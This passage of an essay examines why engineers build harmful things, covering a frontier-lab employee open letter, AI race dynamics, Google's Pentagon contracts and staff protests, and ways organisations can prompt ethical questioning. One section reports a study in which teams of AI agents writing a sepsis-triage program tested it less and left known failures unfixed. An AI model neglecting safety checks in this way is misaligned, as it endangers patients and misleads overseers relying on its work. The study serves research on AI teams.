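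Most employees did not sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count from late July, which divides the signatures by the number of employees each company has on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

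The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI fits Coxon's comparison but is weak evidence for it. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, which must have made signing easier for its employees. The employee totals presumably include salespeople and lawyers. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, so many of the other 96 per cent may never have had to decide whether to sign. Some will have disagreed with the statement, and some may never have thought about the matter.

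Signing also required very little of the signatories. The statement asks governments to prepare for a possible slowdown and doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Soares thought the statement played down the danger. The signatories begin by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He replied that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the commutes it could provide.

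Hubinger, Marks and Barak all work on safety, so thinking about danger is their job. The chief scientists who signed do not work on safety, which suggests that the worry extends beyond the safety teams, but their signatures are weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer who makes training run 3 per cent faster thinks. The developers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed nearly always left possible harm to somebody else. This is especially easy for an engineer at a frontier lab, because the lab has a safety department. Such an engineer might sincerely put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and still never connect that risk with their own work.

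Some staff have tried to guard against this. One Anthropic employee has described listing, before joining, events that would be reasons to quit, which Feynman did not do at Los Alamos. The employee also described resolving not to count salary or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

### Reasons for carrying on

Häggström asks readers to imagine a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that AI companies are putting everyone on Earth at risk and, unlike the driver, have hardly asked them for permission.

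Häggström doesn't believe that the companies' leaders are unaware of the risk. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. Häggström suggests four other explanations for their behaviour, and thinks all of them contribute: someone else will build the technology anyway, it had better be us, we can handle it, and there is money to be made in the short term. He adds that explaining the behaviour does not excuse it. He admits that he is speculating about other people's minds, but Marks, who works among them, names two of the same causes, commercial incentives and the fear of less responsible rivals.

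These two causes call for different remedies. Suppose two labs care only about human survival, and each considers the other careless. To use invented figures, each puts the risk of extinction at 4 per cent if both slow down, 5 per cent if it races alone, 10 per cent if both race, and 12 per cent if only the other lab races. A conscientious lab should then do whatever its rival does, because joining a race cuts the risk from 12 per cent to 10, and joining a slowdown cuts it from 5 per cent to 4. But if neither lab can tell what the other is doing, both may race and end up at 10 per cent when both would have preferred 4. They could avoid this if each could check that the other had slowed down, and a reliable check is one thing the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* might hope to get.

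If a lab could also win the whole market by racing alone, it might race even if it knew its rival had slowed down. Checking would then not be enough, and somebody would have to force both of them to stop. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs as being in this position. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, Anthropic at a reported valuation that could approach 2 trillion dollars and OpenAI at one that could exceed 1 trillion, so survival was probably not their only concern.

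The belief that a rival would be worse has also led people to found new AI labs. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders meant to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. Other people started OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and others later started Anthropic and Musk's xAI because they distrusted OpenAI. These labs can't all have been the most responsible, and each attempt to put the technology in safer hands added another competitor to the race.

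Staff who defend their work also often argue that China would otherwise build the technology first. *Making Sense of the Death Race* replies that people did not say this when OpenAI began, and that anyone who sincerely believed it would at least bring up a treaty. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* have since done something close to that, so the second objection is no longer fair to them, but the first is still a good one. Most people at Los Alamos kept working after they lost their original reason, whereas people in AI seem to have found a new reason whenever they needed one.

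Many developers also hope that AI will cure diseases and make people much richer. How much risk these benefits would justify is partly a matter of judgement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that everyone name the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for them, which he calls their Faust parameter. His own is 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49 per cent. Hubinger's estimate for the next decade is at least five times Aaronson's limit.

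Hubinger can still defend his own job, because the risk he lives with is different from the risk he adds. If an alignment researcher's work cut the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 of the world's eight billion people on average. A researcher who believes their work does this has an excellent reason to stay. But the defence depends on the work reducing the risk, and Miller thinks safety research inside the labs mostly gives them good publicity. Most people who make models more capable, as Coxon did before he left, can't use this defence.

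Yudkowsky and Soares accept that salaries of six or seven figures are part of the story, but they give more weight to habit. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually trade estimates of the probability of doom, often in double digits, and then go back to work. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many of these researchers accept the arguments without quite feeling them, because they have never pictured their own friends and their friends' children dead.

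This is a guess about what other people are thinking, from two men who think the labs should stop. But it comes closer than anything else here to what Arendt meant by thoughtlessness, a failure to see things from other people's standpoint. Eichmann talked in clichés, and a number can be a cliché too. A researcher who says "ten per cent" at lunch has clearly heard of the danger but may still not have thought about it in her sense. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell that researcher from one who has thought about it for years and learned to speak calmly.

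### Harms that need no superintelligence

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, doubts that lab staff are good judges of the danger. Writing in October 2026, he complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's beliefs came from, because they assumed the people who make a technology must understand it best. He thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of super-smart men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now believes it. He acknowledges that Hinton, who no longer works for any lab, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC that September.

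Sceptics have long suspected that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon denied his warning was a "marketing stunt", and he had little to sell, since he was leaving the industry. His denial doesn't answer Ball's complaint, because people can sincerely believe a story that flatters them. If that has happened, even the people who worry most would be thoughtless under Larry Busk's broad definition, which covers anyone who clings to a set of ideas without examining them. But the belief could still be true, even if it is flattering or came from the industry.

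Other critics accept that the fear is sincere but object that it crowds out other concerns. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued in 2023 that talk of imaginary future minds distracts from what AI companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers, flooding the world with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. People can care about both kinds of harm, but the objection exposes a gap in the lab staff's defence. The staff describe extinction as something that would happen if the technology as a whole slipped out of control, almost regardless of who had bought it. A researcher can therefore spend years worrying about superintelligence without asking who will buy the technology and what they will do to other people with it.

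*Pacing the Frontier* discusses emerging risks, security and oversight, but does not mention customers. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at the company Inherent, came closer to discussing them in one of the personal comments published alongside it. He wrote that whether society benefits depends on understanding how large numbers of people use advanced AI systems together, and that this understanding takes time.

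## Google's military contracts and staff protest, 2018 to 2026

Thousands of people at Google have asked who buys their technology and how it is used. In 2018, about 4,000 of them opposed a contract with the US Defense Department, and the company gave it up. In April 2026, more than 600 opposed a much broader contract, and Google signed it on the day they sent their letter. If harm comes from engineers who never consider how their work is used, considering it should help. At Google, it helped a good deal in 2018 but very little in 2026.

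In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whose organisation is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or protest from within, which he called voice. A threat to leave makes a protest harder to ignore. But people who leave can no longer protest from within, and they are often the ones who cared most.

### From Project Maven to the new principles

Google, like Clarifai, worked on the drone-video programme Project Maven. After the petition and several resignations in 2018, Google let its contract expire. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, the contract was worth only a few million dollars, and Palantir took over the work.

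Google published AI principles the same year, promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, says the sale agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, signed the pledge personally. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, lists these promises in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

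Google never stopped working for the military altogether. In Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019), Kent Walker, a senior executive, said the company had Pentagon contracts for cybersecurity, business automation and detecting faked video, and wanted more. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. In 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. About 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5 per cent of its staff, asked the company in May 2024 to end its military contracts, according to The Verge Today's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*.

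In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition for leadership in AI. It now asks whether a project's overall benefits outweigh its risks. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement but later told an interviewer that nothing about the principles had changed. Turner finds this absurd, and he has a point. Staff could tell from the old promises which work Google would refuse, but the new test doesn't exclude any project until someone has weighed its benefits and risks.

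### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Governance as a “Blocker”* explains that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 required contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract did not allow its model, Claude, to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until the Friday of that week to drop both limits.

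Anthropic refused. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation previously reserved for foreign companies, and told military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the deadline and said the deal protected the same two limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Elon Musk's xAI also signed.

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic vs. the U.S. “Department of War”* quotes Dario Amodei's argument that it is existentially important for democracies to use AI for defence. Pentagon officials said they did not want to do either of the things Anthropic had excluded. The two sides disagreed about who should have the final say.

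### What Google signed

On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject a similar deal covering Gemini, the company's main AI model. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses. They wanted Google to refuse all classified work because harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day.

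The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". According to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), both parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not.

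Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google can't see what anyone asks Gemini to do there. Unlike the engineer with the tracking software, Google knows who its customer is, but it has accepted terms under which it may never learn what that customer does with Gemini.

Google did withdraw from one military project in February of that year, after advancing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that would let commanders direct swarms of drones by voice. The company said it lacked resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The purpose of such software is obvious to a reviewer, who would find much less to object to in providing access to a general-purpose model, even if somebody later used the model to direct drones.

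### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner was first concerned about a different government customer, the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2026 its officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published that July, he explains why he thought another petition would fail. He guessed that Pichai could ignore a hundred ordinary researchers but not a few people whom Google would struggle to replace. He thought Jeff Dean alone might be enough. Dean helped lead the Gemini project and had publicly condemned Pretti's death.

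When Turner wrote to him in February, Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business. None of them replied. Dean then agreed to have lunch the following month.

The ultimatum to Anthropic came while Turner was at a conference in Paris on safe and ethical AI. He asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, for a public statement, but Bengio's office declined. Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed to seek a statement from the association that ran the conference. The organisers promised the association's members a vote, but none took place, and the association made no statement. By Turner's account, its interim director said this was partly because Anthropic had already announced it would stand firm.

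Turner had more success inside Google. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Dean also signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, while Google stayed publicly silent. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the brief made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google. Senior managers kept assuring him that the leadership would never accept an "all lawful use" contract.

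He used his holidays to write a 25-page counteroffer, later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It contains two standards:

- A person must make an independent judgement about each use of force against a target. A system that recommends targets too fast for anyone to evaluate them fails this standard, even if an officer approves every one. Defences against incoming missiles are exempt.
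- The government may not use the company's AI to search bulk data and build profiles of people who are not already specific subjects of investigation. It also may not single people out solely for their politics, religion or ethnicity.

The second standard would have ruled out the interior ministry's use of the tracking software. Any application to which either standard was relevant would have to run where the company could monitor it and switch it off.

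A review body of seven senior staff would check contracts, normally within ten working days, but could not block them. All AI employees would receive an annual report of how many times the chief executive had overridden the body's findings, and 30 days' notice of any change to its structure.

The framework also includes a definition relevant to the dispute about culpable ignorance. The company would have "reason to believe" there was misuse if it had "facts that would prompt a reasonable person to inquire further" and did not inquire. Under that rule, the company would not be excused because its engineers were absorbed in a technical problem or because its sales staff chose not to raise the issue.

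Turner took the document to lunch with Dean on March 17 and proposed that Dean head the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On April 1, Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people assess it. One of them passed him to more junior staff, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. When he pressed the two senior people again, they didn't reply. He learned of the signing through a group chat at 11:45 p.m., and he left the company on June 9.

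Turner writes that he used to picture the "responsible" research scientist as someone who posts a tweet, sends a manager a worried message and does not write to executives uninvited. He thinks such roles confine people, and says he doesn't know why some break out of them. He broke out of his because of anger, which he sustained with a phone reminder that showed Pretti's photograph.

His account resembles the interviews in which engineers left possible harm for someone else in the supply chain to deal with. Dean suggested three executives, Hassabis sent the proposal to policy staff, and managers told Turner to trust the leadership. But these people all knew what the contract was about, and many of them apparently disliked it. Curiosity about a technical problem doesn't explain what they did. Each of them could act reasonably for someone in their position without anybody stopping the deal.

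Turner is the only witness to much of this, and some of his conclusions go further than his evidence. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least one binding restriction. But he also accepts that the Pentagon, which had just punished Anthropic for insisting on restrictions, would have refused his framework. Dean may therefore have threatened to resign without winning any restrictions. Dean left Google that August, and Turner updated his essay to credit Dean with honouring his pledge, while noting that no public evidence connects the departure with the contract.

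### Sofia Liguori

Sofia Liguori was much closer to the engineer the argument describes, one absorbed in a technical problem. She had a background in theoretical physics and in training AI to play video games, and she joined DeepMind in May 2023 because it was her "dream company". She worked on routing electricity through the grid more efficiently, which would reduce waste and carbon emissions. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she started.

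Liguori learned about Nimbus during a year of maternity leave, while she watched the war in Gaza from home. Google says Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work. But training materials The Intercept obtained in 2022 showed that Israeli government departments, including the Ministry of Defense, could use Google's tools to detect faces and track objects. Liguori came to describe her own project as "building the nice face of the devil" and to believe that Google was complicit in genocide, an accusation that Israel rejects.

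When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team and asked how they could do their job of finding beneficial uses of AI without even discussing Nimbus. A senior manager refused to put it on the agenda of a team meeting. She posted news articles in internal channels. By her account, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language.

She also signed the April letter. The day after news of the Pentagon contract, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and she formally resigned on October 20, 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter, in which she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

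Liguori's work never changed, and nothing in it indicated a military customer. She started asking questions when she was away from work and had time to think, as the Chicago scientists of the Manhattan Project had and Feynman had not. This fits step 2 rather well, though Liguori gives more weight to becoming a mother during the war.

Her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, even after she left, but she spoke to reporters anyway. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees.

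### The case for supplying the Pentagon

The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports Google's reasons. A spokesperson listed logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure, and called access to Google's ordinary commercial models a "responsible approach to supporting national security". Walker told staff in a memo that the company had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days". He also argued that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology.

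A good argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not Pichai or Amodei. If a company can forbid a lawful military operation, an unelected executive has a veto over national defence. People who welcome that veto when it stops a surveillance programme may object when another executive uses it to abandon an ally. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* adds that a new chief executive or board could quietly drop a company's limits. In June 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which will make it harder for the company to keep principles that cost it money.

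However, the argument depends on the law being adequate, and surveillance law has gaps. American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have AI assemble it into a detailed picture of someone's life. Much of this work is also secret, so voters can't judge it. Turner supports legislation too, so he and the defenders of the deal partly agree about who should eventually set the limits, but they disagree about what a supplier should do in the meantime. His framework would have let contracts for logistics, translation, maintenance and cybersecurity, four of the five uses on Google's list, go ahead without prior review.

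### Why the second protest failed

Former staff point first to the labour market. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) that layoffs had weakened employees and that companies now hope AI will replace engineers. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that there was a "pipeline" of early-career people who could replace those who left. This probably explains why threats from ordinary engineers carried less weight. It is a weaker explanation for the most senior researchers, whom every lab wants to hire, and very few of them seem to have resigned over the contract. By July, Turner knew of only one other person who had resigned over it, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for the Android phone system.

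Competitors' willingness to sign also mattered, although in 2018 it was not enough to keep Google in Maven, which Palantir took over. By 2026, Google's direct rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so Google could present the contract as normal for the industry.

Government pressure was new in 2026. Nobody threatened Google's other business when it dropped Maven, but now Google had just watched the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from military contractors. According to Turner, a judge later called that move illegal retaliation, though Google could not have counted on that ruling when it negotiated. Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Google was seeking more Pentagon work by 2019 and dropped its weapons promise a year before the ultimatum.

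Secrecy made organising harder. Laura Nolan said that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. It never announced the new contract to staff, and one DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter, which had about a thousand signatures by early May. The protesters in 2026 also had to object to uses that nobody outside the Pentagon would be able to see, whereas the Maven protesters could point to a particular programme and its drone footage.

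I don't think the change in management should be treated as a separate cause, because it affected how Google responded to all the others.

Anthropic refused, even though it faced the same labour market and rivals as Google and had been explicitly threatened. Its chief executive already held the view that Google's protesters were urging on their own chief executive. Google's leaders had spent seven years moving the other way. By April 2026, staff were asking them to reverse a policy the leaders believed in, not to drop a small contract that embarrassed them.

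## How organisations can make people ask about use

Google's protesters had to find out about the contracts themselves, organise alongside their jobs and hope that an executive would read what they wrote. A company that wanted its engineers to ask who uses their work could make all of this easier. It could tell them about its customers, which acts on step 3 of the "little Eichmann" argument, or get them to think about the people affected, which acts on step 2. It could also make it easier for engineers who already object to refuse work, which acts on step 4. None of these measures acts on step 1, and probably none should, because companies want engineers who find their work interesting.

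Researchers have tested whether a few of these measures affect what people notice and say, but hardly anyone has tested whether they change what a company sells.

### Telling staff who the customer is

The simplest measure is to keep a list of who buys a product and what they do with it, and to let everyone who works on the product see it. One line about the interior ministry would have been enough to make the tracking engineer ask how the product was being used.

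Many companies leave their staff to find out by accident how their work is used. Hossam Nasr, who joined Microsoft in 2021 and worked on its cloud service, Azure, told In These Times (*AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*) that he had not known the Israeli military was using Azure in the war in Gaza. He helped start a staff campaign against this work and held a vigil on Microsoft's campus in October 2024. He says the company dismissed him by telephone the next day. Google's engineers learned about Project Maven partly from news reports.

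A list can't include what the company doesn't know, such as what the Pentagon does on a classified network or whom a reseller supplies. The company could contractually require resellers to name the final customer for sensitive products, though resellers could still lie. Knowing the customer may change little, as at Clarifai, or even make people more eager to do the work, as it did with Feynman's recruits at Los Alamos.

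### What Facebook's researchers knew

In September and October 2021 the Wall Street Journal published a series based on tens of thousands of internal Facebook documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. As *The Psychology of Building Harmful Things* recounts, the company's own researchers had found that Instagram worsened teenage girls' worries about their bodies and increased suicidal thoughts. Other teams had found that Facebook's algorithms promoted outrage because it kept people engaged. Facebook objected that the Instagram research relied on teenagers' own reports and couldn't show cause and effect. But these employees had asked how people used the product and what it did to them. They presented their answers in slides and sent recommendations to committees, but little changed.

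The essay blames how the findings were passed up through management. Managers at each level had a reason, such as competition, advertising revenue or politics, to treat the problem as manageable. The executives who could change the product saw only summaries of summaries, and their own wealth depended most on the figures the product was built to raise. Researchers who wanted to go further faced non-disclosure agreements and clauses that kept disputes out of court. More thoughtful engineers would not have fixed these incentives, reporting lines or contracts.

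### Permission to object

Staff also need to feel allowed to ask how their work will be used. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "license to critique", a phrase from research on environmental standards in companies. A standard makes it respectable to raise the problems it lists, but can make every other problem seem irrelevant. The paper cites a satire in which a system that turns old people into "high-nutrient slurry" is fair, accountable and transparent. Such a standard covers how well a system is designed, so a system that nobody should build can still meet it.

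Widder and his co-authors recruited 16 people from three company teams and one group of activists. Each team spent an hour and a half playing a card game called What Could Go Wrong?, in which players match a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a plague of locusts. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game differed from discussions of ethics at work.

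At work, colleagues treated a participant's concern as outside the project's "scope", or as an "edge case" that nobody had time for, but seldom said it was mistaken. One man said ethics was not his job because "we have people that do that". Several people were careful about what they said in front of managers. A woman whose colleagues found her "too negative" had begun saving her objections for the things she cared about most. The game felt safer because, as one player explained, nothing said in it would affect next month's pay.

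The same safety makes the game a poor way to change a product, because it commits no one to anything. Widder and colleagues think it is more useful for finding allies. A sample of sixteen people is too small to show how common these pressures are, but two of the three company teams evaluated products for ethical problems as part of their jobs. If even they felt constrained, ordinary engineers presumably feel more constrained. A manager could help by putting "who will use this, and should we build it?" on the agenda. Sofia Liguori's manager at DeepMind refused to do this for the Israeli cloud contract.

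### Stories for the uninterested

An agenda item does little for people who are sure it doesn't concern them. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI). Its governance team wrote templates, ran training and patiently coached people. Data scientists still skipped the sections on fairness, and one team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients it had complied. One data scientist, when asked by the researchers about possible concerns, immediately answered that there were none.

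The researchers then tried what they call sticky stories, which are short accounts of harm that a project might cause. A developer describes the project, and a language model writes the stories and revises them until they are concrete, severe and surprising. In one story, software schedules lift repairs according to how often people use each lift, so it neglects the accessible lift that only one employee needs, and he is trapped in it for hours.

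To test the stories, the researchers recruited 29 practitioners through advertisements about evaluating machine learning in general, so as not to attract only people who already cared about ethics. Each participant looked for possible harms in their own project twice, first without help and then with stories. Some received sticky stories, and others received plain ones of about the same length. The averages were:

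| | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm found in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, said at the start "I don't really believe in it", spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. After reading the stories, this person conceded that the system might work worse on code by people who did not write in English. The few participants who already championed responsible AI changed little.

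Some of the extra time was spent reading, since participants could ask for more stories, and one spent 31 minutes reading five. The lasting effect is much less certain. Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 participants two months later, and nine replied. The six respondents who had read sticky stories described changes such as stricter checks on data, but people who had changed nothing had less reason to reply.

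The stories seem to hold people's attention by surprising them, and this use of curiosity makes them a promising remedy for step 2. But they start from the developer's description of the system, and the tracking engineer would have described a system for a shopping centre. The study also concerned fairness, which mostly means whether products treat some groups worse than others. The ministry's software could harm protesters even if it followed all of them equally well.

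### Lessons from the sites

The Fellowships at Auschwitz for the Study of Professional Ethics (FASPE) takes students and young professionals to Germany and Poland to study what members of their own professions did under the Nazis. It asks them to recognise ordinary professional habits in people like the Topf engineers. This is much easier for them to listen to than an accusation that they are little Eichmanns.

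Obinna, a computer scientist who took part in 2025, writes in *Code, Power, and Responsibility* that the process charts and optimisation problems at the sites were uncomfortably familiar. Three habits worried Obinna: turning people into variables, dividing work until nobody sees the whole, and forgetting earlier failures. The essay suggests starting each design cycle with five minutes' reading about a case that went wrong, and having engineers take turns answering support requests so that they meet the people their mistakes affect. Support work would not have put the tracking engineer in touch with protesters, because they don't contact the company that makes the software.

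Obinna's essay is a personal account by someone who chose to attend an ethics fellowship, and the people who apply for one probably need it least. Erin Cech's surveys of engineering students provide a little evidence for longer training, while the experiment with the ACM's code of ethics suggests that reading the code once has almost no effect.

### Review that can stop a project

Facebook's researchers could recommend changes but not make them. Obinna proposes reviews that can halt a launch, and memos that name the person accountable for each effect of a system. Such reviews address step 3 by having somebody examine the whole system, and step 4 because they can stop it from reaching customers. Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, whereas the review body Alex Turner proposed could only have embarrassed the chief executive.

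Even people whose job is to spot danger can lose the argument when a launch is close. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers who knew that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail advised against launching, but managers overruled them. *The Psychology of Building Harmful Things* draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who found that each safe flight had made a known fault seem more acceptable, until managers wanted proof that a launch was dangerous instead of proof that it was safe. A reviewer who must prove that a general-purpose product will do harm will almost never stop one. Teams building products that follow people or choose targets should therefore have to show who the customer is and why the sale is acceptable.

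Reviewers from outside the company don't depend on its managers for promotion. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, while company leaders signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. By early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills would let a new regulator block dangerous models, and a White House body had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But these plans mainly concern whether a model is dangerous, and a model that passes every safety test can still help a ministry follow protesters.

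### One agent in charge of safety

The best experimental evidence about divided responsibility comes from teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, or $1,080 per patient before any money was spent on the other 73. The agents had to decide whether to miss too many cases or exceed the budget.

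Each team had one manager agent and eight programmer agents, each with its own module. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. With two weaker models, the gaps were only 1 and 5 points. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they found fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These differences accounted for about 84 per cent of the gap across the models.

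Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points compared with an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to about 32 points. When agents built a news recommender, the gap was smaller and diffused responsibility explained less of it.

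These results may not carry over to people. The AI safety lead had no salary, visa or friendship with the manager to protect, and could repair a fault without anyone's permission. In a company, naming a safety lead could make things worse, because everyone else can then say "we have people that do that". The agents also knew both goals from the start, so nobody had hidden the use from them. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. Still, the experiment suggests that a human safety lead would need the power to make changes, which Facebook's researchers did not have.

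### Refusing, and being able to afford it

A right to refuse work or transfer to another project lets engineers act on an objection without resigning. A respondent to Widder and colleagues' survey of engineers with ethical concerns worked at a company where "nobody has to take part in any software projects involving military use". Engineers at other companies found that they needed both seniority and an employer with other projects to ask for a transfer. Obinna notes that some medical staff who refused to take part directly in the Nazi "euthanasia" killings were reassigned, not executed, so a company today should be able to reassign engineers who object.

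A project often continues after someone refuses to work on it. One man who turned down a contract on principle learned that the company had hired someone else. He came to think it would have been more ethical to take the job and do it badly. A right to transfer may make a harmful project run more smoothly by removing everyone who would have objected. But refusal sometimes works, as when a programmer refused to rush out a hospital update that endangered patients and told his manager to write him up or fire him. The managers reconsidered.

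The way engineers are paid affects whether they can afford to act on their concerns. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares that "vest", or become theirs, over several years. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $800,000 that vest evenly over four years. If he leaves after eighteen months, he keeps $300,000 worth and forfeits $500,000 worth, or $1.5 million if the share price has tripled. In the survey, engineers with savings found it easier to act, and one said that life insurance money after his father's death meant he no longer needed the pay.

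Some companies have put even vested shares at risk. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Companies could stop asking for such promises. They could also shorten vesting periods and give longer paid notice, which would help people whose visas depend on their jobs.

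When organisations make it cheaper for employees to leave, fewer of those who disagree stay to argue, which is the drawback Hirschman saw in exit. In 2020 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase told staff to keep politics unrelated to its mission out of the workplace, and offered severance pay to anyone who disagreed and chose to leave. About 60 people, or 5 per cent of staff, accepted.

A union would let engineers refuse work together, and a company can replace one person more easily than a whole team. An interviewee in the survey thought managers would listen if they feared losing "a big chunk of employees". Yet only one of the 21 interviewees brought up unions, and he had tried to organise one alone. Union members may also disagree about war, or value the jobs that a military contract brings. American labour law protects workers who act together over pay and conditions much more clearly than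 it protects those who object to a customer.

### Reporting and the law

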